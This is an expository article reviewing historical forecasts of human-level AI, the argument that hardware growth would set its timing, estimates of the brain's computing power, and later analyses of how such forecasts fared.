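# Forecasts of human-level AI within a generation, and the claim that hardware would be its main limit

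## The argument and its three claims

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do the full range of human intellectual work about as well as people do. Since the 1960s, some researchers have forecast that it would arrive within a generation, and several of them based their forecasts more on hardware than on software. Computers were becoming faster and cheaper at a fairly steady rate, so anyone who could estimate how much computing a brain does could work out roughly when a machine would match it.

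Around that calculation grew a larger case, with three claims in it:

1. Human-level AI is near, because computing power equal to the brain's will soon be cheap and the programs will follow.
2. Earlier AI research fell short of human level because it had too little money and too little computing power, so its failures are weak evidence about the future.
3. Once an AI can improve itself, the hardware it has to run on will be the main limit on its progress.

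### Who made the case

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. His argument relies on the machines' skill at design, not on the supply of hardware. He did expect the first machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but he also thought its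 builders would first need to understand more about the brain, human thought, or both.

Ray Solomonoff took part in the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, and he invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction from data (Grace Solomonoff, *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, 2026). In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he laid out a series of milestones and modeled the final stage with equations in which money spent on computers buys artificial computer scientists, who then make computers cheaper. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean the point at which intelligence greater than ours starts to drive progress and our existing models of the future stop working.

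The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known estimate of the brain's computing power in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), by comparing the retina with robot vision programs. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the start of his career, drew on Moravec in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and proposed getting the software by copying the brain's basic learning principles. Bostrom's paper makes all three claims. Ten years later he pointed out that he had deliberately called his argument a "case", and that one could also outline a case against.

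### Hardware, software and the units

Hardware is the physical machinery of processors, memory and the wiring between them. Software is what can be copied from one machine to another, meaning programs, the methods behind them and, in systems that learn, the numbers they have learned. The contributions of the two can be hard to separate. Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2016 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, gave the example of deep learning, which trains large layered networks of simple artificial neurons. Its progress came from combining certain algorithms with graphics chips that engineers had built for other purposes, and he saw no clear way to divide the credit. He also noted that a great algorithm can make up for weak hardware, and a lot of computation can make up for a crude algorithm. So the amount of hardware that human-level AI needs depends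 on the software.

AI researchers use "compute" to mean the computing power a system has or the number of calculations it performs. Moravec measured it in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. By his account, a vision program needs about 1 MIPS to track a white line and about 100 MIPS to follow a road. Researchers today mostly count in FLOP, or "floating-point operations", each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. MIPS and FLOP do not convert exactly, because many instructions involve no floating-point operations and some involve many.

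FLOP/s measures speed, while FLOP measures the total number of operations. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for one day, or 86,400 seconds, performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. A machine a tenth as fast performs the same total in ten days. The slower machine may be acceptable for creating a program that thousands of people will use, but too slow for holding a conversation.

AI developers use compute in three ways:

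- Training compute goes into creating a model, that is, into adjusting a program's internal numbers until it performs well.
- Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, most of which never end up in a product.
- Inference compute goes into running the finished model.

Solomonoff and Moravec both saw that training a machine and running it have very different costs. Solomonoff observed that the first very intelligent machine would be expensive to train and the next one very cheap, because its owners could copy the contents of the first machine's memory. Moravec imagined factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as anything that fits in a robot, processing large training sets and condensing the results into settings for any number of modest machines. A comparison with the brain is most naturally a comparison of speeds, and it estimates the hardware needed to run a mind.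 It doesn't estimate the compute needed to train one, or to run all the experiments that come before anybody knows what to train.

The last term to define is Moore's law. Intel's *Press Kit* on the subject gives it as a doubling of the number of transistors every two years, with minimal rise in cost. The forecast began with *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, a 1965 magazine article by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel. He had noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and he extrapolated to 65,000 components in 1975. According to *1965*, the Computer History Museum's page on the forecast, the industry kept pace, and in 1975 Moore slowed the expected rate to a doubling every two years.

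Bostrom suggested redefining Moore's law as exponential growth in computing power per inflation-adjusted dollar. This definition suits the argument, which concerns cheap hardware. The growth over twenty years depends heavily on the doubling time. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a dollar buys 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much after twenty years. Doubling every eighteen months, the figure Bostrom started from, gives a factor of about ten thousand, and doubling every four years, as Solomonoff assumed, gives a factor of 32.

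### The hardware argument, premise by premise

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, reduced the claim that AI is near to a short deduction, versions of which they found in Moravec, Solomonoff and Vinge. Without its dates, it goes like this:

1. Computer hardware will keep improving exponentially, and within several decades this will make processing power greater than the human brain's inexpensive.
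2. If processing power on that scale were inexpensive, people would probably develop the software for broadly human-level AI, and then for superhuman AI, within about two decades.
3. Therefore human-level AI will probably exist by the end of those two periods.

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a blog post about the pair's conference talk, gave a version with one more step, from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion. It allows thirty years for the software instead of twenty. The same two people produced both numbers in the same year, which suggests that the estimate isn't firm. Muehlhauser complained that every allowance for the difficulty of software he had seen added to a hardware trend seemed to be based on someone's intuition.

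Premise 1 is a claim about an industry, and one can check it against prices. Sandberg thought it "pretty plausible". Critics usually attack Premise 2, and he named three who had: the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the philosopher David Chalmers. They object that someone can own a very powerful computer without knowing what to run on it. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) argued from the history of AI that software was the biggest bottleneck, and concluded that extrapolating hardware was a poor guide to when human-level AI would come.

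John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, held an older and blunter form of the objection. Moravec, whom McCarthy advised, recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were already sufficient and that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Two of the writers whom Shulman and Sandberg cite are more careful about premise 2 than they appear in the three-line version. Vinge based his forecast "largely" on the hardware trend, but he expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought machine minds would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. Solomonoff's chain of milestones begins with a general theory of problem solving, which he called the most critical bottleneck. He complained that too few people were working on it because commercial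 projects had lured the graduate students away. In his scheme, cheap hardware becomes important later, once somebody has the theory.

Proponents gave several reasons to expect that cheap hardware would lead to the necessary software. Moravec wrote that on a 1-MIPS machine, the best results came from programs that people had finely crafted by hand, but at around 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable parameters that a learning procedure set them better than an overworked programmer could. On this view, learning replaces part of the programmer's work, and more of it as hardware becomes more powerful. Bostrom argued that more powerful computers would help neuroscience researchers run the heavy simulations they needed to find out how the brain learns. Sandberg added that cheap computers let people use larger datasets and search automatically for new algorithms, and that they draw more clever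 people into computer science.

When he and Shulman examined the record up to 2010, though, they found that the link between better hardware and better AI was weak, if real, in many domains. Software improvements often produced larger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, with no comparable leap in machine intelligence. They proposed that this was because invention happens in series. Key algorithms are rare, an experiment has to finish before anyone can build on its result, and 10,000 people working for one year probably cannot outperform 1,000 people working for ten. If they were right, premise 2 could fail even with unlimited cheap hardware, because neither money nor machines could replace the time needed.

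### How the claims hang together, and where they come apart

The claim that past AI research lacked computing power is important because it defends premise 2, that software will follow hardware, against the natural objection that people had tried to write the software for decades and failed. Bostrom answered that those attempts could not have succeeded on the machines of the time, so they show little about how hard the software is to write once the machines are adequate. This removes the objection but supplies no positive evidence for the premise, since researchers who lacked both the hardware and the ideas would have failed in the same way.

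The claims can also be true separately. If McCarthy was right that only a few insights were missing, human-level AI might have been very near, and hardware would not have limited it. Nobody could have predicted the date from a hardware trend, because nobody knows when someone will have those insights.

Brains might instead compute far more than Moravec thought. Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which a minority of participants suspected this, on the grounds that single neurons may be much more capable than most people believe. If they were right, the early researchers were even shorter of hardware than the proponents say, which strengthens the explanation of the slow start. But human-level AI would also be further off, perhaps out of reach, which undermines another of the claims.

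The claim about self-improvement does not depend on when the AI is built. Hardware might be the tightest constraint on an AI built three centuries from now but not on one built tomorrow. To argue against limits on how fast an intelligence can amplify itself, IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* reproduces Sandberg's list of seven possible ones. They are hardware, economic growth, available investment, the need to gather information by experiment, the complexity of software, bandwidth, and delays from the speed of light. The claim that hardware would be the main limit means that it would constrain self-improvement before the other six do, and this needs its own argument.

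Chalmers distinguished two processes that people tend to conflate when they use the word "singularity". In an intelligence explosion, designers create better designers, which create still better ones. In a speed explosion, an idea he traced to Solomonoff, faster chips let artificial engineers finish the next, faster chip sooner. Either could happen without the other, at least in principle. An AI might become much more intelligent on its existing hardware, or it might think a thousand times faster without becoming more intelligent.

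The one real connection between the timing of AI and its later limits was the main point of Shulman and Sandberg's talk. If hardware delays human-level AI, the first one will probably use nearly all the computing its makers can afford, and further growth will have to wait for more machines. If software delays it, hardware will have improved in the meantime, leaving an overhang of spare capacity on which many copies can run at once. So the belief that new ideas are what's missing fits poorly with the belief that hardware would hold back a self-improving AI from the start.

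### What "human-level" means

The people in this debate defined human-level AI differently. Chalmers counted a system as human-level if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and he assumed for simplicity that one scale of intelligence fits all systems. Solomonoff set a narrower milestone, a machine with problem-solving ability near a human's in the areas people designed it for, presumably mathematics, science and industry. Such a machine could still be unable to look after a child or settle a quarrel. Moravec thought abilities of that kind were the hardest for machines to match, including social interaction, locomotion and hand-eye coordination, and he had in mind machines that can interact "as intelligently as any human on any subject". He also thought humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than humans.

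Muehlhauser tried to define human-level AI with numbers. His definition requires a machine that can do 95% of the occupations on the US government's list at least as well as the median person paid to do each job, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the human's cost. He also varied these numbers to show their effect. Someone worried about jobs might choose 70% of occupations, a year of training and human cost. Someone worried about losing control of AI might ignore most occupations and ask when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker in a few of them, such as AI research and computer security, at any price. Machines could meet these definitions many years apart.

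Whether a machine counts as human-level can depend on price alone. A machine that does everything a median worker does, but at 5,000 times the wage, would pass Muehlhauser's main test and fail Moravec's economic one. If its cost halved every two years, it would take about 25 years to fall to the worker's wage. Muehlhauser also expected that by the time a machine reaches human level in the last occupation on the list, it will be vastly better than people at many of the others, so a machine that is exactly at human level in everything may never exist.

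## How earlier forecasts of human-level AI fared

None of the early forecasters defined human-level AI as strictly as Muehlhauser later did, so anyone judging their forecasts must first work out what each of them predicted.

### Turing, Simon, Minsky and Good

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with an "imitation game", now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Guessing gives 50%, so a machine could meet this standard and still lose most of its games. Meeting it also requires far less than the full range of human intellectual work.

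Turing also estimated how much storage a machine would need. Estimates for the brain ran from 10^10 to 10^15 binary digits, and he favoured the low end. He said he would be surprised if the game took more than 10^9, about half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He thought machines were probably fast enough already, because their parts worked about a thousand times as fast as nerve cells. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people might produce 10^9 digits in fifty years if they never threw anything away. Since that was slow, he suggested writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. He admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his forecast, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the experiment.

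By 2000, the hard disk of an ordinary home computer held many times the billion binary digits (125 megabytes) that Turing had allowed, but no program could play the imitation game as well as he had expected. Chatbots built on large language models reached his standard about 25 years late, and they used far more storage than he had allowed.

Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped found AI, made a much broader forecast, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date this sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts, dates it to 1960, which moves the deadline from 1985 to 1980. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes another passage from 1960, in which Simon wrote that it would be surprising if nobody had duplicated the brain's problem-solving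 and information-handling abilities within a decade. He thought that replacing the eyes, hands and legs was much further off.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was forecasting human-level AI, because Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even when machines are better at all of them. In Simon's own example, a computer is a thousand times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation, so the computer should do the arithmetic and the person should take the dictation. Simon's expectation about jobs is therefore compatible with forecasting human-level AI, and his technical forecast failed whichever date one uses. Langlois thought that Simon's economic predictions had held up remarkably well, but he also noted that computers did not duplicate human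 thought in the 1970s.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm", and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell in the 1990s. By then computers could play chess at the highest level, but they still could not do most of what the human intellect can do.

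A more extreme forecast often attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying it. Muehlhauser gives several reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the article described robot demonstrations that Darrach never saw. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

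I. J. Good revised his forecast more than once. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, give or take a factor of one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he guessed 1978 for the whole sequence up to an explosive development in science. By 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994, give or take ten years, which was sixteen years later than his 1962 date.

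These forecasts were not based on a hardware trend. The histories that Muehlhauser read describe young researchers who believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect, and who expected to find out how people think within a few years. In a 1961 discussion, Minsky doubted that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, but he said he could not rule it out. A Samsung smartphone from 2015 is about 2.9 million times as fast as the IBM 704. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was much more sceptical about AI than Minsky, but he didn't think hardware was the main obstacle either. He suspected that a machine good at recognising patterns would need a design that would be very hard to invent. He thought that if people could solve the theoretical problem within a few years,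 the hardware to build the machine would probably be available.

### Michie's survey and the turn to hardware

Others in the field were less optimistic than Simon and Minsky. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, publishing the results in 1973. According to Muehlhauser's rounded figures, 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take more than 50 years. The first two periods ended in 1992 and 2022, so nearly three-fifths of the respondents were too optimistic. The rest may still be right. Michie doesn't seem to have asked how confident they were, and Muehlhauser knew of no other survey on the question until 2005.

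After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. John McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years". A second wave of excitement came in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser concluded that it was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions on one narrow task, such as configuring orders for computers. He found only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992 in the collection of forecasts he used. Two were by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, and all three extrapolated computing power to the level of the brain.

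The hardware argument became prominent after the earlier optimism had collapsed, and most of the dates forecast from it are recent or still to come. Moravec expected sufficiently powerful hardware to be cheap in the 2020s, Bostrom made a case for expecting superintelligence by about 2033, and Solomonoff's milestones put general AI between 2022 and 2076.

In 1993, Vinge wrote that he expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had already been making similar claims for thirty years, so he added fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010), the notes for a conference talk, kept to that schedule and described beings that "surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension". No such beings existed when the thirty years ended in 2023. As of December 2026, AI outperforms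 experts in some intellectual fields but not all, and Vinge's later date, 2030, is still more than three years away.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029". Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, praised this prediction as checkable as written. That was too generous, because the prediction leaves out how long the test lasts and who the judges are. By Turing's five-minute standard, it has already come true. Several hours of questioning by experts would be a much harder test, and closer to what most people mean by human-level AI. Kurzweil relies heavily on Moore's law for his dates, and he places it in a longer history of accelerating evolution and technology.

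### Counting the forecasts

Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Sotala, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried to assess many such forecasts together. For MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, the researchers Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI.

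Armstrong reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If someone gave a range, he took the midpoint. If someone gave a year with a 50% probability, he took that year, and for a group of experts he took the median answer. When people predicted something slightly below or above human level and gave no other date, he used their date unchanged. Much of this took judgement, since someone who says "within 100 years" may or may not mean a range with its midpoint fifty years away.

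Armstrong and Sotala used the dates to test two popular explanations for why AI forecasts are poor. The first, the "Maes-Garreau law", is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The dates did not fit this law, since only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that forecasters always put AI about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make their work seem important but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The dates fit this explanation better. Of 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert (39%).

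They also looked at 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed, and found that the predicted times until human-level AI were distributed much like those in the other forecasts. They concluded that experts' forecasts were no more accurate than those of non-experts, and that recent predictions quite possibly suffered from the same errors as the failed ones.

The failed forecasts' resemblance to the rest is weak evidence about whether the rest will fail, because in 2012 a forecast could have failed only if its date was earlier than 2012. Someone who predicted in 2000 that AI would come in 2060 could not be in the failed group, however wrong the prediction was. The failed group is therefore made up of short forecasts and old ones.

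Armstrong and Sotala had a better reason, independent of their data, to doubt the experts. Psychologists have found that experts judge well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. The arrival of human-level AI is a one-time event, and most people who forecast it get no feedback for decades.

### The correction

The comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a mistake. When Katja Grace, who runs the forecasting project AI Impacts, went through the published data, she found no column that recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column labelled "expert authority", which recorded how someone had arrived at a prediction (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). They therefore counted an AI researcher who gave a model or an argument for a date as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on researchers' opinions as an expert.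 Darrach, who wrote the *Life* article, was one of the "experts". Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016) accepted the correction, attributed the error to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant, and pointed out that Grace could find it only because they had published the data.

Armstrong then redid part of the analysis with the forecasters sorted by occupation, and Grace published his figures, which are in the first two columns of numbers below. The last column, from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, gives the median year from which people in each group seemed to think human-level AI more likely than not. "AGI researchers" work specifically on artificial general intelligence (machines with broad, human-like abilities).

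| Group | AI 10–25 years ahead | AI over 75 years ahead | Median year, forecasts since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

So the groups' forecasts differ by decades, but that doesn't show that any group is accurate. AGI researchers may know something that the other groups don't, or people who were already optimistic about AGI may be more likely to go into the field. The groups are also tiny, with only six futurists and six "others" since 2000. Armstrong still saw a tendency to favour dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the "others", though only about a quarter of ordinary AI researchers' forecasts fell in that range.

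AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned-up version of the list. The project removed duplicates, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years, and large surveys that had been counted as single predictions, apparently including Michie's. It also added a few missing forecasts, leaving 65 in total. People forecasting before and after 2000 put AI about equally far ahead, which fits the idea that it is always twenty years away. But most of the forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so the list is little evidence of how opinion changed over a longer time. The six forecasts from before 1980 were unusually optimistic. All six gave less than the median wait of 30 years, which had a one in 2^6 chance, or about 1.6%, of happening by luck.

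The list also over-represents certain people. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, or one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer a date in public tend to predict earlier dates than people who answer a survey. When AI Impacts compared the public forecasts with surveys of similar groups, the survey dates were about a decade later, though the gap varied a lot and the dates in one survey were slightly earlier.

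### What the failures show

This history contains fewer independent failures than it seems to, which weakens the common conclusion that AI forecasts have always been too optimistic and so today's are too. Armstrong and Sotala counted 15 failed forecasts on a list that included duplicates. The best-known ones came from a few people who knew each other and shared the same assumptions, so the record is closer to one large shared mistake than to sixty years of separate ones.

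Even a long run of failed forecasts wouldn't show that AI is far away. Suppose someone had announced every year since 1960 that human-level AI would arrive within twenty years, and suppose it arrives in 2035. The first 55 announcements, up to 2014, would be wrong and every later one would be right, though the forecaster had learned nothing in between. The failures are a good reason to ignore this person but not to believe the opposite, because someone who always gives the same answer provides no information about the date. Armstrong and Sotala similarly recommended much wider uncertainty about any date for AI.

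Simon and Minsky made their failed forecasts after seeing programs do well on small problems, and they expected the same methods to work on large ones. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called this the "first-step fallacy" and said that people who tried the next step usually ran into a combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities to search grows too fast for any affordable computer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the methods of the time in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. When Muehlhauser read it fifty years later, he thought it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He guessed that if he had spent more than 40 hours studying the field at the time, he would probably have sided with sceptics like Shannon, though he knew that hindsight made this hard to judge.

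But Dreyfus's success doesn't mean his criticisms hold for later forecasts. He often wrote that a "digital computer" could not do something when he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of his day, and a criticism of those techniques no longer applies when researchers switch to others. Examining the argument behind each forecast is more useful than counting how many have failed. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) does this for five well-known cases, including Dreyfus's.

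Moravec, Vinge and Kurzweil relied on the growth of computing power, a trend that had been very reliable. The failure of Simon's forecast doesn't count against that trend, but it does bear on the step from hardware to software, because Simon and Minsky had underestimated how hard the programs would be to write. Armstrong and Sotala put many of these forecasts, including Bostrom's, in a class they called "Moore's law hence AI". They argued that people can predict progress fairly well when it takes only money and hard work, as with faster chips, but can't predict when someone will have a new idea. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture from 1859. They wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a problem of that size, because they recognise how hard insight is to predict. Mathematicians at least knew exactly what they had to prove, whereas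 AI researchers did not know which ideas they were missing. Anyone forecasting AI from hardware therefore has to show that no new ideas are needed, or that cheap hardware will help people find them, and Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often left this step out.

Turing's forecast is the best early test of the claim that hardware would be the main limit, because he estimated the hardware and the program separately. The storage he specified was cheap by 2000, but the program still didn't exist. Critics can treat this as a small example of the hardware argument failing, though defenders can answer that Turing underestimated the hardware needed, since the chatbots that finally met his standard needed far more computing power than he had imagined.

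## How much computing power a human-level mind needs

Turing estimated the brain's storage, but later forecasters wanted its speed because computing speed per dollar followed a trend they could extend. Nobody can measure a brain's speed in instructions, so they worked it out by analogy, and their estimates range from 10^12 to 10^25 operations a second.

### Moravec's retina

The retina is a sheet of about 100 million neurons at the back of the eye. Moravec started there because roboticists had already written programs that did a similar job. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate layers to about a million output cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre signals a difference in light, over space or time, in one patch of the image. Moravec treated this as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about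 100 instructions per detection, and the rest is multiplication:

1. A million detections at 100 instructions each take 100 million instructions.
2. Ten rounds a second take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it needs about 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second.

Most of the uncertainty is in step 3. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness would occupy 0.05 cubic centimetres, and a brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres is 30,000 times that volume. His factor of 100,000 therefore assumes a considerably smaller retina.

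Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its special chips did the chess work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and took this agreement as support for his estimate. But he had no separate measure of that fraction, so the comparison could not rule out a brain a hundred times faster, with Kasparov using about a three-thousandth of it.

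Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second works out to 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He conceded that this probably wasn't enough to simulate a neuron. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Roboticists could write such a program for the retina because they knew roughly what the retina computes. They didn't know this for most of the brain, so his hardware estimate assumes a good deal of progress in software.

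### Counting synapses instead

Bostrom's other estimate does not require knowing what any part of the brain does. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses (connections to other cells) each, 100 signals a second along each synapse, and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he wrote as 10^17 operations a second. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because large pools of neurons often have to fire together for a signal to stand out from the noise.

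His firing rate now looks much too high. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used a colleague's review of the evidence in a much larger forecasting model. Her paper *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) gave 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each firing between 0.1 and 2 times a second. At 5 bits per signal, even the top of both ranges gives only 10^16 bits per second. Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s.

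Anders Sandberg objected to Moravec's scaling in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). He argued that the retina is highly optimised and has to be flat, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might compute significantly more. He also thought Moravec should have compared neuron counts, because tissues differ too much to compare by volume. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Sandberg concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small, but he had the direction wrong, because a smaller multiplier lowers the estimate for the brain, to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.

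Sandberg's own estimate was higher. He grouped the neurons of the cortex into about 10^8 columns of around 100 cells and assumed that each column connects to 1% of the others, which makes 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, the total is 10^16 instructions a second, or 10^10 MIPS.

Moravec had himself scaled by neuron count in the 1980s and got 10^13. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. In his reply to Sandberg, he argued that evolution can build either one large neuron or two small ones with the same materials and energy, so it should maximise computation per unit of volume. He agreed that the retina is not typical, but he couldn't say which way this biased the result. Evolution may have packed the retina unusually full of computation because vision is so important and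 the retina has to be so thin. Or the need for transparency may have kept the retina from using better designs found elsewhere in the brain. He thought counting signals was a poor measure, because the same number of signals can produce very different amounts of useful computation.

The highest estimates are for brain emulation, which means copying a brain's workings in detail without necessarily understanding them. Grace (2015) quotes three figures from a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom, for the levels of detail that participants in their workshop found most plausible. A network of simplified spiking neurons needs 10^18 FLOP/s, a model of the cells' electrical behaviour needs 10^22, and a model that includes their metabolism needs 10^25. Much of the gap between these numbers and Moravec's arises because someone who doesn't know which details matter has to simulate them all.

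### Turning a speed into a date

To get a date, a forecaster counts the doublings between the speed available and the speed required, then multiplies by the doubling time. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations a second. Reaching 10^14 required about six doublings, and Bostrom expected it between 2004 and 2008, depending on whether a doubling took 12 or 18 months. For the estimate based on his synapse count, he gave 2015 or 2024, dates that fit the unrounded 2.5 × 10^17 better than 10^17. These dates were for the world's fastest machines, and he allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get equally fast ones.

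Bostrom tracked the forecast in postscripts. In October 1998 he reported that the US government had ordered a machine of 10^13 operations a second for 2000, on schedule or slightly ahead. In August 2000 he noted that IBM was planning Blue Gene, which would exceed 10^15 by about 2005. The machine IBM actually had in 2005, Blue Gene/L, reached 2.6 × 10^14, well short of the plan but above Moravec's figure and within the predicted window. In October 2005 Bostrom reported this and described the new Blue Brain project's attempt to simulate a column of 10,000 neurons in great detail. Simulating a whole brain in that detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations a second, a hundred times his own upper figure. By March 2008 he had seen no major breakthrough in general AI, and he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku passed his synapse-based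 estimate, also within the predicted window.

Moravec's dates moved more, as he recounted in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. The last row comes from a 2009 article that Grace quotes.

| When he made the forecast | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | Mid-1980s |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | Late 1990s |
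| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 | A $1,000 computer | 2020s |
| 2009 | 10^14 | A home computer | 2029 to 2039 |

Moravec's forecast slipped by forty years between 1974 and 1998, and changes to its target account for the whole delay. He raised his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold and cut the price of a computer to match it from billions of dollars to $1,000. Together these changes require a few hundred million times as much computing per dollar, or about 28 doublings, which take 42 years at 18 months each. He revised the forecast again in 2009, this time because he believed that the fall in costs had slowed since 1990, though Grace knew of no evidence that it had.

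Because computing power grew exponentially, even a large error in the estimate for the brain shifts the forecast date only modestly. A thousandfold error is ten doublings, or 10 to 15 years at the rates Bostrom used. This is the method's best feature, and it explains how people who disagreed so widely about neurons could agree on the early 21st century. It depends on a short doubling time, since at one doubling every four years the same error would shift the date by forty years.

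### Checking the price

The $1,000 machine that Moravec forecast has arrived roughly on time. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999 and performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so $1,999 is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars, although shops have often charged more than the list price and the card needs a computer to run in. The cheaper RTX 5080 launched at $999 with a little over half the speed. That may be enough, because 100 million MIPS is only 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s by a conversion that Grace used.

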